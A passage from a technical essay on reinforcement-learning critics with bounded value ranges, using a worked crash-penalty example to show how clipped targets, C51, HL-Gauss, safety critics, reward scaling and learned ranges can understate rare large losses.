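A floor also affects states whose own targets never reach it. Suppose a crash worth −1000 is certain, there are no other rewards and γ = 0.99. With one-step targets clipped at −10, the critic learns a value of −10 for the last action before the crash. The target one step earlier is 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9, which isn't clipped. But every earlier estimate is computed from the −10, so each is a hundredth of its true value. A hundred steps before the crash, the true value is −1000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −366, and the critic's estimate is about −3.7. A critic with a bounded output and unclipped targets would settle at the same values.

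If the critic learns from complete returns instead, the clip acts on each state separately:

| Steps before the last action | True value | One-step targets clipped at −10 | Complete returns clipped at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1000 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | −904 | −9.0 | −10 |
| 100 | −366 | −3.7 | −10 |
| 300 | −49 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 500 | −6.6 | −0.07 | −6.6 |

One-step targets keep the values in proportion, so the values still change as the agent gets closer to the crash. With complete returns, every state within about 458 steps of the crash has the same value, so the values in that range don't indicate whether the agent is moving towards the crash or away from it.

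The proportions don't protect the agent when avoiding the crash also has a negative value. Suppose the agent can take a detour worth −5 when it is 100 steps from the crash. It should do so, because continuing is worth −366. With one-step targets clipped at −10, however, the agent values continuing at −3.7 and heads towards the crash. Inspecting the targets for that decision wouldn't reveal the cause, because none of them is near the limit.

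### Bounds that match the rewards

A bound is harmless if no true return lies outside it. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin using camera images. An attempt earned 1 if the robot was holding an object at the end and 0 otherwise, so the expected return was essentially the chance of success. The critic had a sigmoid output, which kept its estimates between 0 and 1. After training on 580,000 recorded attempts and another 28,000 collected during fine-tuning, the robots succeeded in 96% of their attempts to grasp objects they had never seen before.

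Kalashnikov and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, −y ln V − (1 − y) ln(1 − V), where y is the target, and found it more stable. When V is the sigmoid of u, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to u is V − y. The gradient of squared error is (V − y) · V(1 − V), where V(1 − V) is the slope of the sigmoid. If the critic gives an attempt a value of 0.99 and it fails, the gradient is 0.99 with cross-entropy and about 0.01 with squared error. Cross-entropy can therefore correct a saturated critic, and the critic's output still settles at the mean target.

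They also subtracted 0.05 for each step before the end, to encourage faster grasping. In one test on the real robots, this raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. The penalty could in principle push targets below 0, though only to −0.05, because the critic's estimate for the next state is never negative. They report that this didn't happen in practice. A larger penalty would not fit the critic's range. If damaging an object gave a reward of −1, an attempt certain to damage it should be worth about −1, but the critic's estimate could go no lower than 0, the value of an attempt that simply misses.

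*Hindsight Experience Replay* clips the targets instead. Its robots learned to push, slide and lift objects, with a reward of −1 for every step the object was away from its goal and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.98, the worst possible return is −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, so the method clips targets to between −50 and 0. For this task, the clip removes only impossible values, such as those produced by errors in the critic's bootstrapped estimates. If a designer reused the code with a −1000 crash penalty and left the clip unchanged, each crash would count as −50, and the agent in the crash example would take the risky action.

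### Bounds estimated from data

Kubo and colleagues estimate the limits during training. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate sequences of five steps. The critic's target is the discounted sum of the five predicted rewards and the target network's value estimate for the state that follows. Errors in the model and the critic can build up in these targets, so the method clips the target network's estimate.

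The program sets the lower limit by dividing the 1st percentile of the simulated rewards by 1 − γ and keeping a running average of the result. It sets the upper limit the same way, using the 99th percentile. The researchers used percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum because occasional extreme rewards would have made the range very wide. In trial runs of an earlier algorithm on a simulated running task, they saw a few extreme rewards and, at some points in training, many extreme targets.

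This method treats rare, very large rewards as noise, which is the wrong assumption for a catastrophe penalty. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0 and a crash gives −1000. The paper sets γ = 0.995, so dividing the 1st percentile of the simulated rewards by 1 − γ multiplies it by 200. If crashes make up less than 1% of those rewards, the floor is no lower than −200. If they make up more than 1%, the 1st percentile is −1000 and the floor moves towards −200,000, which is too low to limit the critic in practice. The method therefore becomes more likely to cut off the value of crashes as the agent gets better at avoiding them.

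The method clips only the estimate that follows the five simulated steps, so a crash within those steps still counts in full and the clipping affects only later crashes. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the floor can't be below 0 while crashes are rare, so a state from which a crash is certain in six steps looks no worse than one where nothing happens.

A range that is too narrow can hurt performance even without a catastrophe penalty. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51 with a range of −10 to 10 for Atari games. They were surprised to find that similar value clipping made DQN perform significantly worse in most games. This is probably because returns can reach 100 when rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so good actions with different values can all be clipped to the upper limit. But C51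 had the same range and outscored DQN on 50 of 57 games, so the harm also depends on the type of critic.

### Critics that estimate the probability of failure

A designer can avoid the problem of range by training a separate critic to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Such safety critics usually follow the equation

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ_safe is a discount factor used only for safety. A failure ends the episode, so it counts only once. If the estimate for the next state lies between 0 and 1, so does the target, and a sigmoid output doesn't clip it. With γ_safe = 1, Q is exactly the probability of a future failure.

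In the crash example, this critic learns a failure probability of 0.01 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. The designer can apply the penalty outside the critic by subtracting 1000 times this probability from the value of the ordinary rewards. This gives the correct values of 0 − 1000 × 0.01 = −10 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one.

The size of the penalty then no longer affects the critic's gradients. With a sigmoid output and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to u never exceeds 1, so one crash in a batch of 64 contributes at most 1/64 to the average. If u is the only weight, a gradient limit of 0.5 would hardly ever reduce a crash's contribution. The rarity of crashes is still a problem because the critic needs enough of them to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from 0.

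In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic on an easier task where failures were acceptable. The agent then learned a harder task while the critic blocked any action with an estimated failure probability above a threshold. In a simulated navigation task with lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one trained with soft actor-critic alone. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any alternative, but performed the task better with soft actor-critic.

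The threshold plays the role that the size of the penalty plays in an ordinary critic. In the navigation task, the agent went around the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and took the narrow path between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. The default threshold of 0.1 would allow the risky action in the crash example even if the critic's estimate were perfect. To block it, the threshold would have to be below 0.01. The paper's safety proof doesn't cover this case at the default threshold, because it assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

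The discount factor can also make the critic's value small for failures that its range could represent. The default γ_safe in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments was 0.7. A failure that is certain to happen seven steps ahead has a value of 0.7⁷, about 0.08, which is below the safety threshold of 0.1. If every step carries a 1% risk of a crash, the critic's value is about 0.02, although the chance of crashing within 100 steps is 63%. An agent can therefore pass the safety check at every step and still be likely to crash.

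*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) adds a second policy to the safety critic. When the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, this recovery policy takes over to reduce the risk. The critic has a sigmoid output and trains on squared error. It learns first from recorded failures, which people can collect under supervision, and then from the agent's own experience. For caution, the method trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher risk estimate.

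The researchers compared methods by their ratio of successes to safety violations on six simulated tasks and one task on a physical robot. The method did 2 to 20 times better than the next best one in simulation, and 3 times better on the robot. In one task, it still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. One alternative was an ordinary reward penalty, which the paper describes as surprisingly effective but sensitive to its size. The agent with that penalty didn't receive the recorded failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from estimating a probability.

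Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried different discount factors for the critic. A higher discount factor gave earlier warning of failures, but setting it too high spread the estimated risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent couldn't avoid it.

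In the object-handling tasks, a recovery policy that followed the critic's gradient did much worse than one that used a learned model to compare possible actions. The researchers suggest that the model helped compensate for the critic's errors. Saturation may also have contributed, because the slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%, where the agent most needs the gradient to guide it.

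A suitable range doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure during training, but its agents sometimes failed even with the threshold set to zero. The paper attributes this mainly to errors in the neural network early in training.

A failure probability also doesn't measure how bad the failure is. A scratched bumper and a fatal collision both count as 1, so a designer who wants the agent to treat them differently needs a separate critic for each. The expected penalty is then the sum of each failure's probability times its penalty. If the penalty is 10 for a scratch and 1000 for a collision, an action with a 20% chance of a scratch has an expected penalty of 2, while an action with a 1% chance of a collision has one of 10. A single critic would estimate failure probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01, so the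 action that risks a collision would appear safer.

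## How fixed-range distributional critics such as C51 cut off large losses

A distributional critic estimates the probability of each possible return instead of only the mean, so it can represent a 1% chance of a crash separately from the other outcomes. C51, the best-known design, covers only a fixed range of returns and treats any loss below that range as the lowest return in it. With its original range, C51 values the risky action in the crash example at −0.1 instead of −10.

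### How C51 builds and learns a distribution

Bellemare and colleagues kept DQN's network but changed its output. For each action, the network produces 51 numbers, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Each probability belongs to a fixed return, called an atom. The atoms run from V_min = −10 to V_max = 10 in steps of 0.4. An action's value is the mean of its distribution, and the agent takes the action with the highest mean except when it occasionally explores at random.

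C51 turns each transition into a target distribution in four steps:

1. It takes the target network's distribution for the best action in the next state.
2. It multiplies every atom by γ and adds the reward, which shrinks the distribution and then shifts it.
3. It moves any result below −10 up to −10, and any result above 10 down to 10.
4. It divides the probability of each result between the two neighbouring atoms, with more going to the nearer one. This step is the projection.

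For example, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1, the atom at 2 moves to 0.98, which lies between the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2. The projection assigns 55% of its probability to 0.8 and 45% to 1.2, so the mean is still 0.98. The atom at −10 moves to −10.9, but the third step puts it back at −10, which removes 0.9 of the loss before the critic is trained on the target.

The network then trains on the cross-entropy between the target probabilities pᵢ and its own probabilities p̂ᵢ:

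−Σ pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ

The gradient with respect to the i-th output before the softmax is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the network's probability for atom i and pᵢ is the target's. This gradient averages to zero when the network's probabilities equal the average of the targets, so C51 learns how often each atom occurs.

### Where the range came from

Bellemare and colleagues chose the range of −10 to 10 after preliminary experiments on five Atari games. They say the range lets the designer change the learning problem by "treating all extremal returns" beyond it as equivalent.

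Bellemare and colleagues had little reason to worry about large losses in these games. They kept DQN's reward clipping, so no single reward was below −1. In Space Invaders, which they illustrate, returns are never below 0, so the lower limit of the range cut nothing off. C51 also did well in games where rewards are rare, such as Venture and Private Eye, and Bellemare and colleagues suggest that distributions are better at passing information about rare events back to earlier states. But clipping limited the reward for a single rare event to at most 1, well inside the range.

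### Bounded gradients without the Huber bias

Each component of the cross-entropy gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the gradient with respect to one action's outputs has a norm of at most √2, whether the penalty is −10 or −1,000,000. *How Does Return Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (2022) proves a similar bound for the weights of a linear critic. That bound depends on the number of atoms and the size of the state's features, not on the rewards.

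The Huber loss also bounds the gradient, but it biases the mean. Cross-entropy does not, because the size of an outcome determines which atom receives the probability and doesn't affect the strength of the update. If the range extended down to −1000, C51 would learn a 1% probability at −1000 and a 99% probability at 0, which gives the correct mean of −10.

Gradient clipping is also much less of a problem for these critics. Suppose a critic's only weights are its outputs for the risky action, it has settled on the right probabilities, and a batch of 64 contains one crash. The gradient then has a length of about 0.008, far below the common limit of 0.5. A squared-error critic that had settled at −10 would have a gradient of length about 5.6 on the same batch, and clipping would cut it by more than 90%.

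Switching from a Huber-trained critic to C51 therefore removes one obstacle to learning the penalty, but whether the critic then learns the right value depends on V_min.

### The crash example

C51 moves the crash target of −1000 up to −10 and puts all of its probability on the lowest atom. An uneventful outcome puts all of it on the atom at 0. After enough training, the critic gives the lowest atom a probability of 0.01, and the mean is

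0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.1

The safe action's return of −1 falls halfway between the atoms at −1.2 and −0.8, so C51 gives each a probability of 0.5 and learns the correct mean of −1. The agent still takes the risk, because the risky action's learned value, 0.01 × V_min, is higher than −1. It would avoid the risk only if V_min were below −100. The same condition applies to a critic with clipped targets, because C51 also clips every outcome before averaging.

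A larger penalty, such as −1,000,000, makes no difference because it is also assigned to the atom at −10. Adding atoms within the same range doesn't help either, because it only reduces the spacing between them, although Bellemare and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of atoms.

The learned distribution still contains the correct probability of a crash. Bellemare and colleagues credit part of C51's success to keeping different outcomes separate. In one Space Invaders position, three of the actions led to losing the game, and the critic showed the loss as a distinct peak at 0 instead of blending it with the returns from surviving. But the agent chooses actions by their mean return, to which a 1% chance of −10 contributes only −0.1. Bellemare and colleagues left choosing actions from the whole distribution to future work.

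C51 can also cut off losses when every reward fits inside its range. Suppose a step with a reward of −5 leads to a state with a 10% chance of a −9 penalty and otherwise no reward, with no discounting. The correct value of the first step is −5.9. C51 shifts the penalty from −9 to −14 and moves it back to −10, the bottom of the range, so the critic learns 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. The range has to cover whole returns, including what the agent loses before the penalty. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states, as it does with other clipped targets.

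### What the convergence proofs assume

*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) gave the first convergence proofs for this kind of critic. Its analysis relies on the projection preserving the mean of the target, which is true only for targets inside the range. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Achab, Alami and colleagues, 2023) states this condition explicitly.

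Rowland and colleagues prove that a critic that only evaluates a fixed policy converges even if some targets fall outside the range. With such targets, however, it can converge to the wrong mean, such as −0.1 in the crash example.

When the agent also uses the critic to choose its actions, the proof that it ends up with the best policy requires two further assumptions. Every target must lie inside the range before projection, and there must be only one best policy. With a floor of −10, the first crash violates the assumption about targets, and the agent settles on the worse action.

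A designer can check the first assumption by hand. A target built from the lowest atom is r + γV_min, and it stays inside the range if

r + γV_min ≥ V_min, or V_min ≤ r/(1 − γ)

This must hold for the lowest reward on any step that doesn't end the episode, and V_min must also be no higher than the lowest reward on a step that does. With −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a final penalty of −1000, these conditions require V_min to be at most −100 and at most −1000, so −1000 satisfies both. That is also the lowest possible return in this task. The same check applies to V_max and the highest rewards.

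Without the second assumption, the learned distributions can keep changing instead of settling, as Achab and colleagues showed in a small task where every policy is equally good. Their method replaces the next state's distribution with its mean before projecting, and it converges without this assumption. But it uses the same projection, so it would still move a crash target of −1000 to the lowest atom.

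All of Rowland and colleagues' proofs concern critics that store a separate distribution for each state and action. The proofs also use a simpler update than C51's cross-entropy update, mixing a small fraction of the target distribution into the current estimate. Rowland and colleagues left open whether the cross-entropy version converges. *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) has since proved convergence for a version that transforms the gradient before each step. In the crash example, both kinds of update lead to −0.1 because C51 cuts off the large loss when it builds the target.

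### An error bound that barely registers the crash

Rowland and colleagues also bound how far the learned distribution can be from the true one when some returns lie outside the range. They measure this with the Cramér distance. If F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities that two distributions give to a return of x or less, the squared distance is

D² = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

This distance is useful because each projected update multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most √γ, so the estimates converge.

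Suppose that true returns extend at most δ beyond either end of the range, and that the probability of a return outside the range is at most q. Their Proposition 4 then states that

D² ≤ (Δ + 2q²δ)/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the spacing between atoms. The first term is the error from using a grid, and the second is the error from truncation.

In the crash example, q = 0.01, and δ = 990 because the crash lies 990 below the floor. The truncation term is 2 × 0.0001 × 990, or about 0.2. That is half the atom spacing of 0.4, so cutting off the crash adds less to the bound than rounding returns to the grid does. Yet the learned mean is wrong by 9.9, and the agent chooses the wrong action.

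The Cramér distance barely reflects the error in the mean because it squares differences in cumulative probability. The true and learned cumulative probabilities differ by 0.01 everywhere between −1000 and −10, so the squared distance is 0.01² × 990, or about 0.099, while the error in the mean is 0.01 × 990 = 9.9. Moving a return that has probability 1 by 0.099 would produce the same Cramér distance but change the mean by only 0.099.

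The gap between the error in the mean and the squared distance widens when the catastrophe is rarer but proportionally larger. If a penalty of −100,000 has a probability of 0.0001, its expected value is still −10 and truncation at −10 still puts the mean off by about 10, but the squared distance falls to about 0.001.

Rowland and colleagues prove that C51's projection finds the distribution on the available atoms that is closest to the target in Cramér distance. In the crash example, that distribution has a 1% chance of −10. A distribution with a 10% chance of −10 has a mean of −1, which would make the two actions equal, but its squared distance from the true distribution is about 0.18, compared with 0.099 for the one with a 1% chance. Training on the Cramér distance directly, which Rowland and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement to C51, would therefore still leave the risky action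 valued at −0.1.

A designer who uses the bound to choose a range can also pick the wrong one. With 51 atoms between −1000 and 1000, the spacing is 40 and no returns lie outside the range. For this one-step task γ can be set to 0, so the bound is 40, compared with about 0.6 for the original range. The wider range looks about 67 times worse, although only it gives the correct mean of −10. Rowland and colleagues recommend concentrating the atoms around the true range of returns, which is sound advice as long as that range includes the rare returns as well as the common ones.

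The 1-Wasserstein distance would reveal the problem because it adds up the differences in probability without squaring them. In the crash example, it equals 9.9, the same as the error in the mean. Rowland and colleagues mention that the projected updates also converge in this distance, but they state their error bounds in the Cramér distance.

### HL-Gauss

A critic can use atoms and cross-entropy without learning the distribution of returns. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues tested one such method, HL-Gauss, in *Stop Regressing* (2024). It replaces the ordinary target, a single number, with a narrow bell curve centred on that number. It divides the range into equal bins, gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it, and trains the network on these shares with cross-entropy. The critic's estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the network's probabilities. The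 curve's standard deviation is usually 0.75 of a bin's width, which spreads the target over about six bins.

HL-Gauss beat squared error on about three quarters of 60 Atari games and did better than C51 overall. In simulated robot manipulation, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues also tried squared error with the same softmax output, which bounds the values in the same way, and found no improvement, so the gains came mostly from the cross-entropy loss.

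HL-Gauss was reported to be robust to noisy rewards and to large targets, but neither test included a rare, large loss. The first test added random noise between 0 and at most 1 to every reward in recorded Atari games. At γ = 0.99, the strongest noise adds about 50 to the return of a long game, so returns could go far above the upper limit of 10, but the noise never lowered a return. In the second test, a network with a range of −40 to 40 had to fit values that rose in stages to about 33.

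Programs differ in how they handle a target outside the range. With 51 bins between −10 and 10, the bell curve has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The code that Farebrother and colleagues published computes the share of the curve in each bin without first clipping the target, then divides by the total share inside the range so that the shares add up to 1. If the target is −11, only about 0.03% of the curve lies inside the range. After the division, almost all the probability is in the lowest bin, and the target counts as about −9.8.

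If the target is more than about 1.6 below the range, the share inside it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the code then divides zero by zero. A crash target of −1000 would therefore produce an invalid loss, and a single update could make all the network's weights invalid, though this failure is easy to notice.

A programmer would probably fix this by clipping the target to the range first, but the method would then fail without raising an error. Half of the bell curve around −10 lies outside the range, and rescaling the other half gives the crash a value of about −9.7. The critic then values the risky action at about −0.097, so the agent chooses it.

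Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this error. If Z is the share of the curve inside the range, then

error = (1 − Z) × (mean of the part inside − mean of the part outside)

They argue that it is enough to keep the share of the target distribution outside the range, 1 − Z, close to zero, and they use this share to adjust the range during training. But the share can't exceed 1. It is almost exactly 1 for targets of both −12 and −1000, although the errors are about 2 and 990. Averaged over the outcomes of the risky action, it is only about 0.01 in both cases. Like the Cramér distance, it depends on how often a target falls outside the range, but hardly on how far.

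HL-Gauss has an advantage over C51 when a possible loss lies in a later state, because it averages the next state's distribution into a single number before it applies the range. In the earlier example with a reward of −5 followed by a 10% chance of −9, its target is −5.9, which fits inside the range, while C51 learns −5.5. Averaging first doesn't help with a −1000 crash, because that target is already outside the range when the crash happens.

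### Why distributional agents did well on Lunar Lander

Obando-Ceron and Castro found that distributional learning seemed to be required for good performance on Lunar Lander, where a crash loses the agent 100 points. In 100 runs of each agent, plain DQN and two other agents that estimate only the mean did poorly, while the distributional agents did much better. This result looks surprising if C51 cuts off large losses.

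With its original range of −10 to 10, C51 would have distorted the task badly. It would have counted a crash as −10 and a landing as 10, the same value as touching the ground with one leg.

But for Rainbow, the agent that includes C51, Obando-Ceron and Castro list 51 atoms and a V_max of 200, which is 20 times the original value. They don't list V_min. If the range was symmetric, as in the original C51, it went down to −200 with atoms 8 apart. The crash then falls halfway between the atoms at −104 and −96, and the projection preserves its full size.

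Some of the other successful agents had no fixed range. They learned quantiles of the return, which can go as low as needed to fit the data. The good results on Lunar Lander therefore came from critics that could represent the low return from a crash.

Plain DQN also did much better on Lunar Lander once squared error replaced the Huber loss, so the result doesn't prove that an agent needs a distribution to learn this task. C51 may do better partly because cross-entropy doesn't cap the influence of a 100-point crash, whereas a Huber threshold of 1 does. Multi-step targets, which carry the effect of a crash back several steps at once, were one of the two additions that helped DQN most on this task.

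A range that suits Lunar Lander can be too narrow for a larger penalty. If a designer kept V_min at −200 and raised the crash penalty to −1000, the critic would count each crash as −200. In the crash example, where the chance of a crash is 1%, the critic would value the risky action at −2, and the agent would still choose correctly. If that chance were 0.4%, the correct value would be −4, but the critic would learn −0.8 and the agent would take the risk.

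## Choosing a range, or a critic without one

When a penalty lies far outside the usual returns, a designer can widen the critic's range, let a program set the range, compress the scale, or use a critic with no fixed range. In the crash example, several of these options still produce an estimate that doesn't reflect the penalty, and those that recover the correct value of −10 have other drawbacks.

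### Widening the range

C51 learns the right mean if its lowest atom is at −1000 or below. With 51 atoms between −1000 and 10, neighbouring atoms are 20.2 apart. The safe action's return of −1 then falls between the atoms at −10.2 and 10, and the projection gives them probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.46. The mean is still −1 if the network learns these probabilities exactly, but if it puts 5 percentage points too much on the lower atom, the mean falls to about −2.

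The action's value is even more sensitive to the probability of the lowest atom. An error of 0.001 in that probability shifts the value by about 1, which is as large as the safe action's penalty. Adding atoms doesn't help, because the lowest one stays at −1000. Restoring the original spacing of 0.4 would take 2,526 atoms, and the same error would still shift the value by about 1.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the task. Any critic that learns the true mean needs about 9,900 tries of the risky action to reduce the standard error from chance alone to 1. The wide range adds a second source of error, because a softmax never gives an atom a probability of exactly zero. Before training, when all 51 atoms are equally likely, every action has a value of −495. If the outputs are stored in a table and trained by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, the leftover probability still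 makes the safe action's estimated value about 1 too low after a million updates. A network usually learns faster, but training must still remove the same bias.

A wide range also depends on C51 splitting each return's probability between the two neighbouring atoms. Rowland and colleagues note that their guarantee for the agent's final policy would fail if the projection moved each return to the nearest atom instead. In the crash example, rounding would move an uneventful return of 0 to the atom at 10 and the safe return of −1 to the atom at −10.2. The agent would then value the risky action at −0.1 and the safe action at −10.2, so it would take the risk.

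The atoms don't have to be evenly spaced. The critic can keep the 51 original atoms between −10 and 10 and add one at −1000. The projection still preserves the mean of any return in the gap. For a discounted crash of −990, it puts about 99% of the probability on −1000 and 1% on −10. The critic learns a value of −10 for the risky action, keeps its fine resolution for ordinary returns, and has only one distant atom to collect leftover probability. Under the same training, its estimate for the safe action would be about 0.04 too low after a million updates, instead of 1 too low. The critic no longer distinguishes a certain loss of 505 from an even chance of losing 10 or 1000, but this doesn't affect an agent that acts on the mean.

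### Setting the range for each family of tasks

Many designers choose the range by hand. In *D2 Actor Critic*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained D2AC, an agent with a C51-style critic, on three families of tasks. They describe the range as the most critical setting to adapt to the task. The table shows their ranges and how each would affect the crash example.

| Tasks | Range | Atoms | Spacing | Value of the risky action |
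|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated locomotion (DeepMind Control Suite) | −1000 to 1000 | 201 | 10 | −10 |
| Escaping a predator in a maze | −200 to 200 | 201 | 2 | −2 |
| Robot manipulation with goals | −50 to 0 | 101 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the manipulation range, the same interval to which *Hindsight Experience Replay* clips its targets, would lead the agent to take the risk. In the maze, the agent gets −1 when the predator catches it, so even being caught at every step would give a return of only −100 at the paper's γ of 0.99.

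The locomotion range is much wider than the task requires. Chang and colleagues point out that rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1, so discounted returns can't exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. Only about 11 of D2AC's 201 atoms cover that interval, but D2AC still ended with higher scores than every other model-free method in the comparison on all 12 locomotion tasks. Zhang, Han and colleagues didn't test other ranges, so closer spacing might have produced better results, but atoms 10 apart were good enough to learn difficult tasks such as making a simulated dog trot. This is some reassurance for a designer who needs a wide range, though none of the tasks required the critic to estimate the probability of a rare loss to within 0.001.

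Fixed ranges are also spreading to language model training. *Start Classifying* (2026) applies HL-Gauss to the critics used in this training and defines their targets on an interval chosen beforehand. A penalty below that interval would be cut off at the lower bound here too.

### Scaling the rewards to fit the range

Another approach is to keep one range for every task and rescale the rewards to fit it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in SimbaV2, an agent with 101 atoms between −5 and 5. The program keeps a running discounted return G, its standard deviation σ_G and its highest value so far, G_max. It then divides each reward by

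max(σ_G, G_max/5)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first term keeps the size of the targets steady. The second is meant to keep them inside the range. Without it, an agent that earns high returns very consistently has a small σ_G, and dividing by it pushes the targets past the upper limit.

The formula's second term tracks the highest return, so a large loss doesn't affect it. In the crash example the highest return is 0, and the divisor is the standard deviation, which is about 99.5 if the agent always takes the risky action. Dividing by this turns the crash into −10.05, which the program cuts to −5, or about −498 in the original units. The critic then values the risky action at about −5 in the original units, half the correct amount, but still ranks it correctly.

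As with PPO's reward scaling, the divisor falls to about 10 if the agent takes the risky action in only 1% of tries. The critic's floor is then −50 in the original units, and the risky action gets a value of −0.5, which is higher than the safe action's. The critic ranks the two actions correctly only while the agent takes the risky one in more than about 4% of tries. An agent that learned to avoid the crash could therefore gradually return to the risky action until new crashes raised the divisor again.

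Tracking the largest absolute return instead would fix this. After one crash, the divisor would never fall below 200, and −1000 would sit exactly on the lowest atom. The atoms would then be 20 apart in the original units, so the loss of resolution would be about the same as from widening C51's range.

On 57 simulated control tasks, SimbaV2 had an average normalised score of 0.892. Removing the second term lowered it to 0.868, removing the scaling altogether lowered it to 0.852, and replacing the categorical critic with one trained on squared error lowered it to 0.846. Each variant had only three runs per task, and the confidence intervals overlap. The second term mattered most on the easier locomotion tasks, where returns are consistently high. Lee and colleagues designed it to handle such returns, and it works on those tasks, but learning from a rare loss is a different problem.

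### Learning the range

Chang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Support Endpoint Learning (DySEL), trains a second network to output the two ends of the range. It builds on HL-Gauss, and Z is again the share of a target's bell curve that falls inside the range. DySEL looks for the critic and the range that minimise

α · max(|V_min|, |V_max|) + (1/α) · cross-entropy

subject to 1 − Z ≤ 0.005.

The first term penalises a wide range, because wide bins blur small differences in value. The constraint limits the share of the targets that falls outside the range. DySEL enforces it by weighting that share with a multiplier λ, which grows while the batch average is above 0.005 and shrinks while it is below. The setting α balances the width penalty against the cross-entropy.

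The width penalty and the constraint were both necessary. The range grew indefinitely without the penalty, because a range wide enough to put every target in the same bin makes the cross-entropy trivially small. Without the constraint, the range stayed too narrow on tasks where returns grew during training, such as teaching a simulated cheetah to run.

Chang and colleagues compared DySEL with a fixed range of −100 to 100, both with 128 bins, on 11 locomotion and manipulation tasks with ten runs each. DySEL did about as well on most tasks and clearly better on some, mainly those with a humanoid body. They chose α separately for each task using the same runs they report, and they acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. They also tested fixing the range from the start at the one DySEL had ended with. This helped on two tasks but did worse than the learned range on two others, where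 the best range widened over time.

Because the fixed range already covered every possible return in these tasks, DySEL's gains must have come from narrowing it. A catastrophe penalty requires a method that widens the range instead.

The range would not widen to include the crash. Suppose it starts at −10 to 10, as in the experiments, and every sample comes from the risky action. The average leak is then about 0.01, twice the tolerance, so λ grows. But λ can move the lower end only if a small move would reduce the leak. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 here, so the target is 3,300 standard deviations below the range. Moving the lower end from −10 to −11 has no measurable effect on the leak, so the gradient is zero however large λ becomes. The program would probably stop before then anyway, because HL-Gauss runs into a division by zero with distant targets.

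If the programmer prevents the failure by clipping the target to the range, half of the bell curve lies outside the range and the gradient is no longer zero. For a crash with a probability of 1%, the average leak is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which equals the tolerance. The leak is below the tolerance if the crash is rarer or if the batch also contains safe actions, and the width penalty keeps pulling the range in towards the ordinary targets. In those cases the method settles on a value of about −0.1 or closer to zero, as C51 does with its original range.

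If the crash is certain and the program clips the target, the average leak is 0.5, and the lower end of the range can move down step by step until it reaches −1000. Like a cap on updates, a learned range therefore lets the critic learn a large loss that happens every time, but not a rare one. With a smaller tolerance, the critic could learn rarer losses, but the range would be wider for every other state.

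Even if the range reached −1000, it would probably also extend to about 1000. The width penalty acts only on the larger of the two ends, and the ranges DySEL learned were almost symmetric. Each of the 128 bins would be about 16 wide, and half of them would cover returns that the crash example can't produce. Chang and colleagues suggest penalising the two ends separately, but leave that to future work.

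A learned range is useful when nobody knows how large the returns will be. The designer of a catastrophe penalty chooses the size of the largest single loss, so they can work out the lowest return by hand.

### Compressing the scale

Some critics train on a compressed version of the return, so that after compression a return of -1000 is less than 1000 times as far from zero as a return of -1. Zhang, Han and colleagues credit MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, three agents that plan or train with a learned model of their environment, with popularizing a related kind of critic. This critic uses a two-hot target, which represents a single number by splitting probability between the two nearest bins. Like HL-Gauss and unlike C51, it averages the next state's distribution into a single number before building the target.

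MuZero applies a transform close to a square root:

h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

This turns −1000 into about −31.6 and −1 into about −0.42. The bins are evenly spaced on the transformed scale. To read out a value, the program averages the bins and then applies the inverse of h. In the crash example, the average is 0.01 × (−31.6) = −0.316, and the inverse turns that into about −0.73. The agent takes the risk because −0.73 is higher than −1.

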